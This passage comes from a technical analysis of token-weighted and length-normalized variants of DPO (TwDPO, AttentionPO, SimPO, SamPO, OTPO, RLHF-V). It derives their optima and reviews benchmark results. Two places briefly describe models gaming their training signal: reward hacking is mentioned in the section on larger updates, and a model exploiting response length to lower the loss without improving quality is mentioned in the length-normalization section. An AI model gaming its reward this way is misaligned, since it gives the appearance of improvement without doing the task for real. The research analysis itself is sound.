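$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta w(s)}\right).$$

Repeating the step for each token, from last to first, gives the whole policy. Each token has its own temperature, $\beta w(s)$, whereas ordinary DPO uses $\beta$ for every token.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the same equations with one β for all tokens. The closest precedent for the weights is *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which infers rewards from demonstrations and weights the entropy term at each state. The optimal policy is still soft, but its randomness varies with the weight.

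Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and multiplying by $\beta w(s_t)$ gives, for the token that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$,

$$\beta w(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The left-hand side is the token's term in the weighted loss. Summed over a response, the values in between cancel and leave

$$\beta\sum_t w(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V(x).$$

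Two responses to the same prompt share $V(x)$, so it cancels and the weighted margin equals the true reward gap. The loss reaches its population minimum when this equality holds. Rafailov and colleagues derived the equal-weight version of this identity for ordinary DPO.

Only $\pi^*$ reaches the minimum. Suppose some policy's weighted scores equal $r(x,y)$ minus a constant. Let $U(s)$ be that constant plus the sum of the weighted log-ratios up to $s$. Then $U$ equals $r(x,y)$ at the end of the response, and because the next-token probabilities sum to one, it obeys the same recursion as $V$. So $U$ equals $V$, and the policy is $\pi^*$.

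The identity also shows directly that $\pi^*$ maximizes the weighted objective. Substituting it for $r(x,y)$, the objective for any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$V(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t w(s_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

The second term subtracts a weighted sum of KL divergences over prefixes, which is zero only at $\pi^*$. This sum identifies the true optimum, although Huang and colleagues consider that optimum intractable because the weighted objective isn't a proper KL divergence between the policy and the optimum. They are right that no single divergence over whole responses identifies it.

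In the backward solution, the normalizing sums cancel within each response, because the value at a prefix, which contains that prefix's normalizing sum, is also the $Q$ of the token before it. *Se-DPO* (2026), which gives each token its own β, leaves out this link by solving the problem separately at each position. It notes in a footnote that the sums then generally don't cancel between the chosen and rejected responses, because the two pass through different prefixes. This is consistent with the backward solution, where the sums don't cancel between responses either. Zhang reports the same difficulty for another set of token-by-token targets, which multiply to the response-level optimum only if their accumulated normalizers are constant across responses.

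**The weighted and ordinary optima agree only if the weight is exactly 1 at every prefix where ordinary DPO's optimum changes the next-token probabilities.** Suppose one policy satisfies both identities, with log-ratios $\ell_t$. Subtracting one identity from the other shows that $\sum_t (w(s_t)-1)\,\ell_t$ is the same for every response. So at a prefix where any next token would end the response, $(w(s)-1)\,\ell$ must be the same for all tokens. If $w(s) \neq 1$, the log-ratios are all equal, and they must be zero because both next-token distributions sum to one. Either way the term is zero, so the same argument applies one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

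A filler word can have any weight without changing the optimum, provided the optimum leaves that word's probability unchanged. But TwDPO's weights must average 1, so lowering the weight of filler words raises the weight of other tokens, and the optimum changes if those include a token that training is supposed to change.

A weight in a different place in the loss would not change the optimum. Zhang trains by regression, minimizing the squared error between a log-ratio and its target value. Multiplying each squared error by a positive weight doesn't change which policy has zero error, provided the policy class contains it. With the soft values $V$ as targets, this works token by token, so a token weight could affect learning without affecting the population optimum. However, this method needs the soft value at every prefix, which preference pairs don't provide.

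### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, A or B followed by C or D, and the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25. With β = 1, let the rewards be 1 for AC, 1 for AD, 1.1 for BC and −3 for BD. A is the safe first token because it earns 1 whichever token follows, while B earns slightly more if C follows and much less if D does.

With equal weights, BC comes out most likely. Now put a weight of 2 on the second token:

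- After A, both continuations have a value of 1, so the policy keeps C and D at 50 percent each and $V(A) = 1$.
- After B, $V(B) = 2\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{1.1/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-3/2}\big) = -0.04$, and the policy chooses D 11.4 percent of the time. With equal weights it would be 1.6 percent, and the value of B would be 0.42.
- At the first token, the odds of A against B are $e^{1}$ to $e^{-0.04}$, so B has a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.36.

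| Weights on the two tokens | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.231 | 0.030 |
| 2/3 and 4/3 (averaging 1) | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.231 | 0.011 |
| 1 and 1/2 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.439 | 0.000 |

The most likely response changes from BC to AC and AD, which tie, and the average reward falls from 1.01 to 0.90. Rescaling the weights to average 1 doesn't prevent the change. The first token has a weight of 1 in the top two rows, but its probabilities differ because the penalty on the second token makes it harder to avoid D after choosing B. A token's weight can therefore change the choice of tokens that come well before it.

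$V(s)$ approaches the average value of the reference model's continuations as $w(s)$ grows, and the value of the best continuation as $w(s)$ shrinks. For B, these limits are −0.95 and 1.1. Increasing the weight on later tokens therefore makes the policy less likely to choose openings that need careful follow-up.

We can check the telescoping for BC. Its log-ratios are −0.652 and 0.572, with weights of 1 and 2, so their weighted sum is 0.492, which equals its reward of 1.1 minus $V(x) = 0.608$. Ordinary DPO would reach the same policy if the four rewards were 1, 1, 0.53 and −1.52, and this change to the rewards fails the equal-change test.

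The example also shows a slip in Huang and colleagues' derivation. They treat the product of weighted token probabilities as an ordinary probability, which gives a normalizing sum $Z(x)$ of 1.06. For the policy's own probabilities to sum to one, $Z(x)$ must be $e^{0.608}$, or 1.84. This doesn't affect the loss, because the normalizer cancels there.

### Weights that depend on the token or on the pair

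In the backward solution, the weight is the same for every token the policy might choose at a prefix. Suppose instead that it depends on the token itself, as it would if "Yes" always had a larger weight than "perhaps". Write it $w(s,a)$. Setting the derivative of the one-step objective to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\beta w(s,a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - \lambda(s) - \beta w(s,a).$$

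The last term is new. A weight that is the same for all tokens merges with $\lambda(s)$, but here it differs between tokens. Let $\bar w(s)$ be the average weight under the optimal policy. The weighted log-ratios then sum to

$$r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\sum_t\big(w(s_t,y_t) - \bar w(s_t)\big).$$

The extra sum varies between responses, so it doesn't cancel when two responses are compared, and the loss no longer matches the weighted objective. A policy that fits the loss would be optimal for a different reward that includes a bonus for tokens of above-average weight.

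*Weighted Entropy Modification for Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) quotes a theorem of Guiaşu's that contains the same term. For outcomes with weights $w_i$, the weighted entropy is greatest when $p_i = e^{-\zeta/w_i - 1}$, where $\zeta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outcomes with different weights therefore have different probabilities, even when nothing else distinguishes them.

As a result, the weighted objective can give the policy a bonus for moving away from the reference model. Take two tokens with equal rewards, a reference model that splits evenly between them, weights of 1 and 2, and β = 1. The best policy ought to be the reference model, and it is the optimum under TwDPO's loss. But the weighted objective is maximized by putting 65 percent on the token with weight 1 and 35 percent on the token with weight 2, where the weighted "penalty" is −0.08. This can't happen with prefix-dependent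 weights, because every term is then a positive weight times a KL divergence, which is never negative. For token-dependent weights, the loss may well be more sensible than the objective that is supposed to justify it.

In AttentionPO, the verdict comes after both responses, so the weight on "The" in the Canberra response can also depend on the later word "Canberra" and on the rejected response. Rescaling makes a token's weight depend on the length of its whole response as well. But the objective averages over responses that the policy generates, and these have no paired response from which to determine their weights.

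If the same response can have different weights in different pairs, there may be no policy that fits every comparison. Suppose the rewards of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the model's only choice is the city. Suppose also that the city names have a weight of 4 when Canberra is compared with Melbourne, and a weight of 1 in the other two pairs. Then Canberra's log-ratio must exceed Sydney's by 1, and Sydney's must exceed Melbourne's by 1, which puts Canberra's 2 above Melbourne's. But the comparison between Canberra and Melbourne requires a gap of 0.5, so no policy can fit all three. Training would settle on a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data, a dependence that a fully flexible policy avoids in ordinary DPO.

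*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) presents the equal-weight telescoping identity as standard, but warns that an arbitrary scorer of text need not satisfy it. Likewise, the exact result doesn't carry over to a weighted loss just because its weights look like measures of importance.

### Larger updates toward a closer target

Huang and colleagues describe two effects of giving a token a large weight. The weight multiplies the token's term in the gradient, so they expect the model to learn more on heavily weighted tokens. It also increases the penalty for departing from the reference model on that token, so the model is freer to depart on unimportant tokens than on important ones.

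For prefix-dependent weights, both descriptions are correct. The optimal log-ratio is $(Q(s,a)-V(s))/(\beta w(s))$, so doubling a token's weight halves its optimal log-ratio if $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ stays the same. A larger weight therefore moves the log-ratio faster, but toward an optimum closer to its starting value, which is why the weighted run in the Australian example led only at first.

Which effect dominates depends on how far training goes. Huang and colleagues use a β of 0.005 and make one pass over about 60,000 pairs. At that β, predicting a preference with 90 percent confidence requires the weighted log-ratios of the two responses to differ by about 440, or almost 0.9 for each of the roughly 500 tokens in a pair. If training stops well short of this, the larger gradients probably matter more than the closer target. The labels also make the closer target matter less, since a pair with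 a single label has no finite target.

Huang and colleagues defend the tighter penalty by arguing that important tokens dominate the implicit reward and so are most susceptible to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better. This concern is reasonable when preferences are noisy. But if the attention weights correctly identify the word that makes a response wrong, the penalty is strictest on the word that most needs to change.

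In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) instead loosened the penalty on important tokens. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the pretrained model tended to process the number as if it were shorter. The pretrained model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so they multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of that model's certainty. Because this certainty depends only on the prefix, the exact result covers this scheme.

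The model with the adjusted penalty learned the task significantly better. With the standard penalty, the model's probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value, as expected if the penalty were pulling those tokens toward the reference model. The experiment is small, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted penalty stays strong where the pretrained model is confidently wrong.

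Other reinforcement learning methods differ in where they make the penalty strong. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) strengthens it where the model's next token is already nearly certain, to keep the policy from becoming too deterministic. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps it on tokens that are essential to the reasoning, as AttentionPO does, and removes it from redundant tokens once a response exceeds its length limit. The first method's penalty depends partly on the sampled token, and the second's partly on the finished length. The prefix contains neither, so the exact optima of both methods would include extra terms.

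Weights based on position alone are simpler, because the position is known before the policy chooses the token. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) makes the weights in DPO decay along the response so that training concentrates on the opening. If the weight at position $t$ were $0.98^t$, it would fall to 0.13 by the hundredth token. At the population optimum, the early tokens that the method is meant to prioritize would stay closest to the reference model, while the late ones would follow the reward with little constraint.

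### A bound too loose for attention weights

In place of an exact solution, Huang and colleagues bound the distance between two policies. One maximizes the weighted objective, and the other satisfies the equation behind their loss. They assume that no weight differs from 1 by more than δ and that no token's log-ratio exceeds $C$ in size. Their theorem states that the total variation distance between the two policies is at most

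$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta C}{2}}\left(\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+L_{\mathrm{opt}}}+\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\tilde L}\right),$$

where the $L$s are the average response lengths under the ordinary DPO optimum, the weighted optimum and the policy that fits the loss. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. It never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 has no content.

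A weight of about 33 on the heaviest token puts δ near 32. The estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages, whereas δ has to cover the most extreme token in any response. The instruction-tuned model's data give nearly the same number, with a mean largest share of 0.092 and a mean length of 357. With δ = 32 and average lengths of 269, the bound is about $186\sqrt{C}$. It is below 1 only if $C$ is less than 0.00003, which means that training changes no token's probability by more than 0.003 percent of its value. If training may change a token's probability by a factor of up to 2.7 ($C = 1$), the bound is below 1 only if every weight is within 0.001 of 1.

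The bound is loose partly because the proof compares the two policies indirectly, by showing that each is close to the ordinary DPO optimum. So it can be informative only when the weights are so nearly equal that the method is almost ordinary DPO. In the two-token example with weights of 2/3 and 4/3, the bound is 3.0, but the two policies are identical, as they are for any positive prefix-dependent weights. Both are 0.12 away from the ordinary optimum. For the attention weights, we can't tell from the bound or the exact result how far apart the two policies are.

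### Results against ordinary DPO

Huang and colleagues mainly tested AttentionPO on two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often the judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

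| Benchmark | Instruct model, DPO | Instruct model, AttentionPO | Base model, DPO | Base model, AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 49.0% | 60.8% | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 44.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| MT-Bench | 6.73 | 7.19 | 6.54 | 6.52 |
| Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 52.1% | 38.5% | 49.7% |

With the instruction-tuned model, AttentionPO gained most on AlpacaEval and lost slightly on Arena-Hard. With the base model (here, the one trained on example answers), it gained most on Arena-Hard and lost slightly on AlpacaEval. Three repeated evaluations confirmed both gains and the instruction-tuned model's loss on Arena-Hard (52.3 against 55.3), but the base model's loss on AlpacaEval became nearly a tie (21.7 against 21.9). The repetitions used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. With a 7-billion-parameter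 Mistral model, AttentionPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lost on MT-Bench.

Some of the base model's gain may come from longer answers. Its Arena-Hard responses averaged 1,157 tokens, compared with 921 for DPO, and its advantage on AlpacaEval disappears once the benchmark controls for length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained base model wrote even longer answers and won only 10 percent of comparisons. On the instruction-tuned model, the lengths were almost equal, at 553 and 533 tokens.

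These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights. Huang and colleagues tuned AttentionPO's β over four values, but their DPO results come from models that other researchers had trained with their own settings. The weights act as token-by-token changes to β, so the most informative comparison would be a run with the same code, the same β and every weight set to 1.

There is better evidence that the placement of the weights matters. When Huang and colleagues trained the base model with attention weights from the instruction-tuned model, its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 21.6 to 27.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2. The instruction-tuned model did worse with the base model's weights, scoring 48.5 and 45.7, both below DPO. Within each comparison, only the source of the weights changed. But changing the source changes both the gradients and the optimum, so we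 can't tell from the scores which was responsible.

In another variant, the instruction-tuned model rated the importance of each phrase from 1 to 5, seeing one response at a time, so no weight in a response could be more than five times another. The variant scored 61.4 on Arena-Hard, the highest result for that model, and 58.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. However, it was trained on about 10,000 pairs for five epochs instead of 60,000 for one, so the flatter weights may not be the reason for these scores.

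Restoring the first token's original attention share changed benchmark scores little, even though that share averages 8 percent in the instruction-tuned model's data, which corresponds to a weight of about 29 in a response of average length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 60.8 to 61.1, Arena-Hard fell from 52.1 to 51.6, and MT-Bench fell from 7.19 to 6.93. The exact result doesn't strictly apply to these weights, but it suggests a possible reason. A large weight is harmless at a token whose probabilities the optimum would leave unchanged, and the first token of a response may often be such a token.

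## Dividing by length: SimPO, SamPO and OTPO

In AttentionPO, as in ordinary DPO, a longer response has more total weight than a shorter one. Many methods remove this difference by dividing each response's summed log-ratio by its length, giving every token a weight of $1/|y|$. Model developers still use this simple weighting. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) both describe length-normalized DPO with a reference model and a β of 5. In a 500-token response, that β gives each token's log-ratio a coefficient of 0.01, a typical value for DPO.

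*Limite 1B* gives the usual reason for dividing by length. DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so the margin grows with the number of tokens, and part of the gap between a long and a short response reflects length rather than quality.

### The optimum when the reference model stays

A response's length is unknown until it ends, so $1/|y|$ is not a prefix-dependent weight and the backward solution for TwDPO doesn't cover it. But all tokens in a response share the same weight, so we can solve for whole responses directly. At the population optimum, the length-normalized scores differ between responses by exactly the true reward gaps:

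$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c\big)}{\beta}.$$

The constant $c$ depends only on the prompt. Raising $c$ lowers every probability, so if responses have a maximum length, exactly one value of $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response whose reward equals $c$ keeps its reference probability.

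This policy is the KL-regularized optimum for a different reward, $|y|(r-c)$, which is the original reward minus $c$, multiplied by the response's length. If every response had the same length $n$, the result would be ordinary DPO with a KL penalty of $\beta/n$. When lengths differ, the change in reward generally fails the equal-change test, so the optimal policy changes.

Suppose the model can answer the Australian question in three ways, and the reference model gives each the same probability. People prefer either correct answer to the wrong one 90 percent of the time and have no preference between the two correct ones. Let β be 1 for ordinary DPO and 7 for the normalized version, so that the two methods treat seven-token responses the same way. The lower half of the table replaces the short correct answer with a short wrong one.

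| Response | Tokens | Ordinary DPO | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 2 | 47% | 39% |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 7 | 47% | 55% |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 7 | 5% | 6% |
| | | | |
| "Sydney." | 2 | 9% | 22% |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 7 | 82% | 70% |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 7 | 9% | 8% |

Two equally good responses have the same average log-ratio per token, but the longer one has a total log-ratio further from zero because it has more tokens. Length normalization therefore favours the longer response if their reward is above $c$, and the shorter one if it is below. In both cases the shorter response stays closer to the reference model, so a short wrong answer keeps a larger share of its original probability after training than a long one.

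At its population optimum, ordinary DPO changes the probabilities of equally good responses by the same factor, whatever their lengths. Dividing by length would introduce a length effect there, so the argument in *Limite 1B* must be about training.

Correcting for length in DPO has good support. If training lowers the log-ratio of every token by 0.01, ordinary DPO's margin rises by 0.01β for each extra token in the rejected response. A model can therefore reduce the loss without learning anything about quality, by making all the training text less likely when the chosen responses are shorter, or more likely when they are longer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested both cases with two sets of 27,000 pairs from the same dataset. The starting model, a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2, averaged 49.7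 on five benchmarks. Training it with DPO on pairs with longer chosen responses raised the average to 51.0. Training it on pairs with shorter chosen responses lowered the average to 40.6, and its score for following formatting instructions fell from 37 to 6.

The bias also seems stronger outside the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes measurements by Park and colleagues in which DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data similar to its training data, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Even with an explicit length penalty, length explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in this reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

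Dividing by length has a side effect on text that both responses share. In ordinary DPO, a shared prefix cancels out of the margin. After the division, its summed log-ratio has a coefficient of

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right),$$

which is zero only if the lengths are equal. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city.", with 7 and 11 tokens. Each opening token then counts 36 percent as much as "Canberra", and training makes the opening more likely. If the longer response were the chosen one, the coefficient would be negative, and the loss would reward making the opening less likely, even though the chosen response begins with it.

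### SimPO: no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model and require the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

SimPO's training score is meant to match what guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability of a response's tokens. In a DPO-trained model, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the opposite order by average log-probability.

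Without the margin, the population optimum is $\log\pi(y\mid x) = |y|(r(x,y)-c)/\beta$. A log-probability can't be positive, so $c$ is at least as high as the best reward. Every response is then on the side of $c$ where length counts against it, and the shorter of two equally good responses is always more likely. If the model's only choices were "Canberra." and the full sentence, and people liked them equally, SimPO's optimum would be 71 percent for the short answer and 29 percent for the long one, whatever the model did before training. Length-normalized DPO would leave both at their reference probabilities. (This compares individual responses. There are far more long responses than short ones, so the average length could still be high.)

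SimPO also has no reference model to keep garbled text unlikely. In DPO's optimum, a garbled sentence stays unlikely unless its reward is very high, because the formula multiplies its small reference probability by a factor that grows with reward. In SimPO's optimum, a garbled sentence is as likely as a fluent one with the same length and reward, so only the preference comparisons can make it unlikely.

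The margin γ changes the target again. With γ = 1 and unlimited comparisons, a 90 percent preference requires a score gap of 3.1 instead of 2.2. The margin stretches gaps unevenly, so true gaps of 1 and 2 become 1.65 and 2.88. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two stretched gaps between neighbours add up to 3.30, but the direct comparison of the first and last requires 2.88. No policy can fit all three comparisons, which is also the case with weights that depend on the pair.

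Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness (entropy), added to the reward $r$. Its optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where α is the size of the bonus. They say that length normalization and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from this derivation. They also write that these additions leave the connection to the entropy objective unaltered. This is true of the derivation, but the additions do change the optimum.

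Çağatan and Akgün optimized the entropy objective directly by reinforcement learning, with the entropy term divided by length, and training often failed. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarization, no version beat the starting model, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. A 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low learning rate, but did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero. These were single runs on small, old models, but the results make it unlikely that SimPO's success comes from the objective behind it. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin restrain SimPO.

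SimPO's results also depend on the learning rate. In a September 2024 update, Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at several rates. Raising the rate from 0.0000004 to 0.000001 increased the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 38.8 to 53.7 percent but cut its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77.9 to 57.4 percent. Both runs used the same loss, so the difference comes from how far training went. Gemma 2 9B showed almost no such trade-off.

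Meng and colleagues also tested length normalization with and without the reference model, on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models:

| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| DPO divided by length | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
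| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without the division | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

Dividing by length gave DPO nearly all of SimPO's advantage on the base model but made DPO worse on the instruction-tuned model. Meng and colleagues point out that the base model's preference data had a strong length bias, while the instruction-tuned model's chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths. That fits the training explanation, since the division has little bias to remove when the lengths already match. SimPO needs the division in both cases, because raw log-probabilities fall with every added token and there is no reference model to offset this. Without the division, the models produced long, repetitive text.

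SimPO can also overcorrect. When Lu and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue dataset, the model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where a preferred response in the data offered to provide some links, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's in 79 percent of comparisons. On summaries, where SimPO also produced the shortest text, it won only 33 percent.

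A policy can produce shorter answers and still have a length bias. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) computed the reward for which each trained policy would be the KL-regularized optimum. SimPO's policy produced shorter answers than DPO's, but the reward computed for it depended on length just as much. This is unsurprising given the formula for SimPO's optimum, because when the average log-probability differs from the reference model's by a fixed amount, the total difference grows with the length of the response.

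### SamPO and OTPO: equal totals

Adding the same constant to every token's log-ratio leaves the margin unchanged whenever the two responses have the same total weight, whatever that total is. Length normalization sets it to 1. SamPO, proposed by Lu and colleagues, sets it to the length of the shorter response by keeping all of that response's tokens and a random sample of equal size from the longer one. Kept tokens have a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so a token in the longer response has an average weight of $|y_{\text{short}}|/|y_{\text{long}}|$.

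On the pairs with shorter chosen responses, where DPO had fallen to 40.6, SamPO scored 49.7. On the full dataset, SamPO raised the Tulu model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score to 17.6 percent, compared with 15.0 for DPO, and shortened its answers from 372 to 339 tokens. An averaging variant scored 14.5, but it equalized the totals at the mean of the two lengths instead of the shorter one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling versus averaging.

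Unlike $1/|y|$, SamPO's weights depend on the pair, because the other response's length affects how many of a response's tokens are kept. For example, three responses might have 10, 20 and 40 tokens and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 and the random weights replaced by their averages, the mean log-ratios would have to differ by 0.1 between the first two, by 0.05 between the last two, and by 0.2 between the first and the last. The first two differences add up to 0.15, not 0.2, so again no policy fits all three pairs.

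OTPO keeps SamPO's total but distributes it according to meaning. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, argue that content appearing in both responses is more likely to address the question, much as a majority vote picks out the likeliest answer. So OTPO gives more weight to what the responses share, which is the opposite of stressing the words that differ. It works as follows:

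1. Take the model's last-layer internal vector for every token in both responses, and compute the distance $M_{ij}$ between token $i$ of the chosen response and token $j$ of the rejected one.
2. Find a table of nonnegative numbers $\Gamma_{ij}$ that matches tokens at low total cost, by minimizing
$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}+\epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}+\epsilon_2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{row sums},\mathbf 1)+\mathrm{KL}(\text{column sums},\mathbf 1)\big).$$
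The middle term controls how widely each token's matches spread. The last one pulls the token weights toward DPO's value of 1 without forcing them to equal it, so tokens with no close counterpart can lose weight.
3. Use the row sums as weights for the chosen response and the column sums for the rejected one, rescaled so that each set adds up to the length of the shorter response.

OTPO's weights depend on the pair even when all responses have the same length, because changing the rejected response changes the distances. There is therefore no general guarantee that a single policy can fit every comparison under OTPO.

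The preference for shared content should also give large weights to the tokens of a shared prefix, because their vectors are identical in both responses and match perfectly. But if a token's two weights are equal, it cancels out of the margin, so its weight contributes nothing. Suppose the five opening tokens in the Australian pair get 6 of the 7 units of weight, leaving 0.5 each for the city and the full stop. If the city is the model's only choice, halving its weight from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of 9 to 1, which moves the population optimum from 90 to 99 percent Canberra.

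Li and colleagues tested OTPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and their ablation separates the matching from the equal totals:

| Weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2,168 |
| Matching, each response keeps its own total | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2,167 |
| Uniform weights, equal totals | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1,796 |
| OTPO (matching and equal totals) | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1,791 |

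Equal totals alone accounted for 4.5 of OTPO's 5.2-point gain over DPO. Matching added 0.4 points by itself and 0.8 on top of equal totals. So most of the benefit came from correcting for length, and little from identifying important tokens. The raw win rate fell as the answers became shorter. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 75.0 percent with DPO to 70.5 with OTPO, but not with a second training set, HelpSteer2. OTPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 0.5 to 1.7 points with HelpSteer2 and on a 3-billion-parameter model.

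Two human experts compared OTPO's and DPO's answers to 50 questions with the untrained model's. They preferred OTPO's answers 62 and 64 percent of the time, and DPO's 46 and 50 percent. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. In later tests by Huang and colleagues with the same Llama model, OTPO beat DPO by 2.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but lost by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard.

### Length normalization on top of attention weights

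Huang and colleagues also tried dividing by length in AttentionPO. They removed the factor $|y|$ from the weights, so that each response's weights summed to 1, and raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | AttentionPO | With length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 58.3% | 55.7% |
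| MT-Bench | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

The change of β mostly offsets the division by length. The two versions have the same overall strength at 400 tokens, since 2.0/400 is 0.005, and the training responses average about 360 tokens. The normalized version penalizes a 100-token response four times as heavily as the unnormalized version does, and a 1,000-token response 40% as heavily. So the comparison mainly tests how the penalty should vary with length, though it includes only one value of β for the normalized version.

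Huang and colleagues conjecture that the normalized loss makes the model maximize its average reward per token, at the expense of the total. The exact optimum doesn't support this explanation. Human preferences determine the reward of a response whether or not the loss divides by length, and with equal token weights, dividing by length gives the optimum for reward *multiplied* by length, which would favour long answers when they are good. The answers appear to have become shorter instead, because the raw win rate fell while the length-controlled one rose, and the score on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction, fell most. A more likely cause is that normalization removed the easy gains from length during training, as it did for DPO.

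## Upweighting corrected segments: dense DPO in RLHF-V

AttentionPO and OTPO use a model's internal signals to estimate which tokens matter. An earlier method, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), relied on people to mark them. It trains models that answer questions about images. These models often hallucinate, mentioning things the image doesn't show. Annotators corrected the hallucinations, and dense direct preference optimization (dense DPO), a variant of DPO, gave the corrected words five times the weight of the rest.

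Ordinary DPO is an equivalent way of solving the usual RLHF objective. Yu and colleagues also call dense DPO "equivalent", but this is true only in special cases, because a word's weight depends on the answer it is compared with.

### Corrections instead of rankings

Annotators usually rank whole responses. Yu and colleagues argue that this works badly for long image descriptions, because two descriptions often have different errors and annotators can't agree on which is better. Even a clear ranking doesn't identify the wrong words, so the model may instead learn some irrelevant feature of the preferred responses. If annotators only fix the errors in a response, the original and corrected versions differ almost entirely in accuracy.

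The data consist of about 1,400 answers from an image model called Muffin, each paired with its corrected version. The answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41 percent of the errors, positions for 20 percent and numbers for 16.5 percent. Most of the rest concern attributes and actions.

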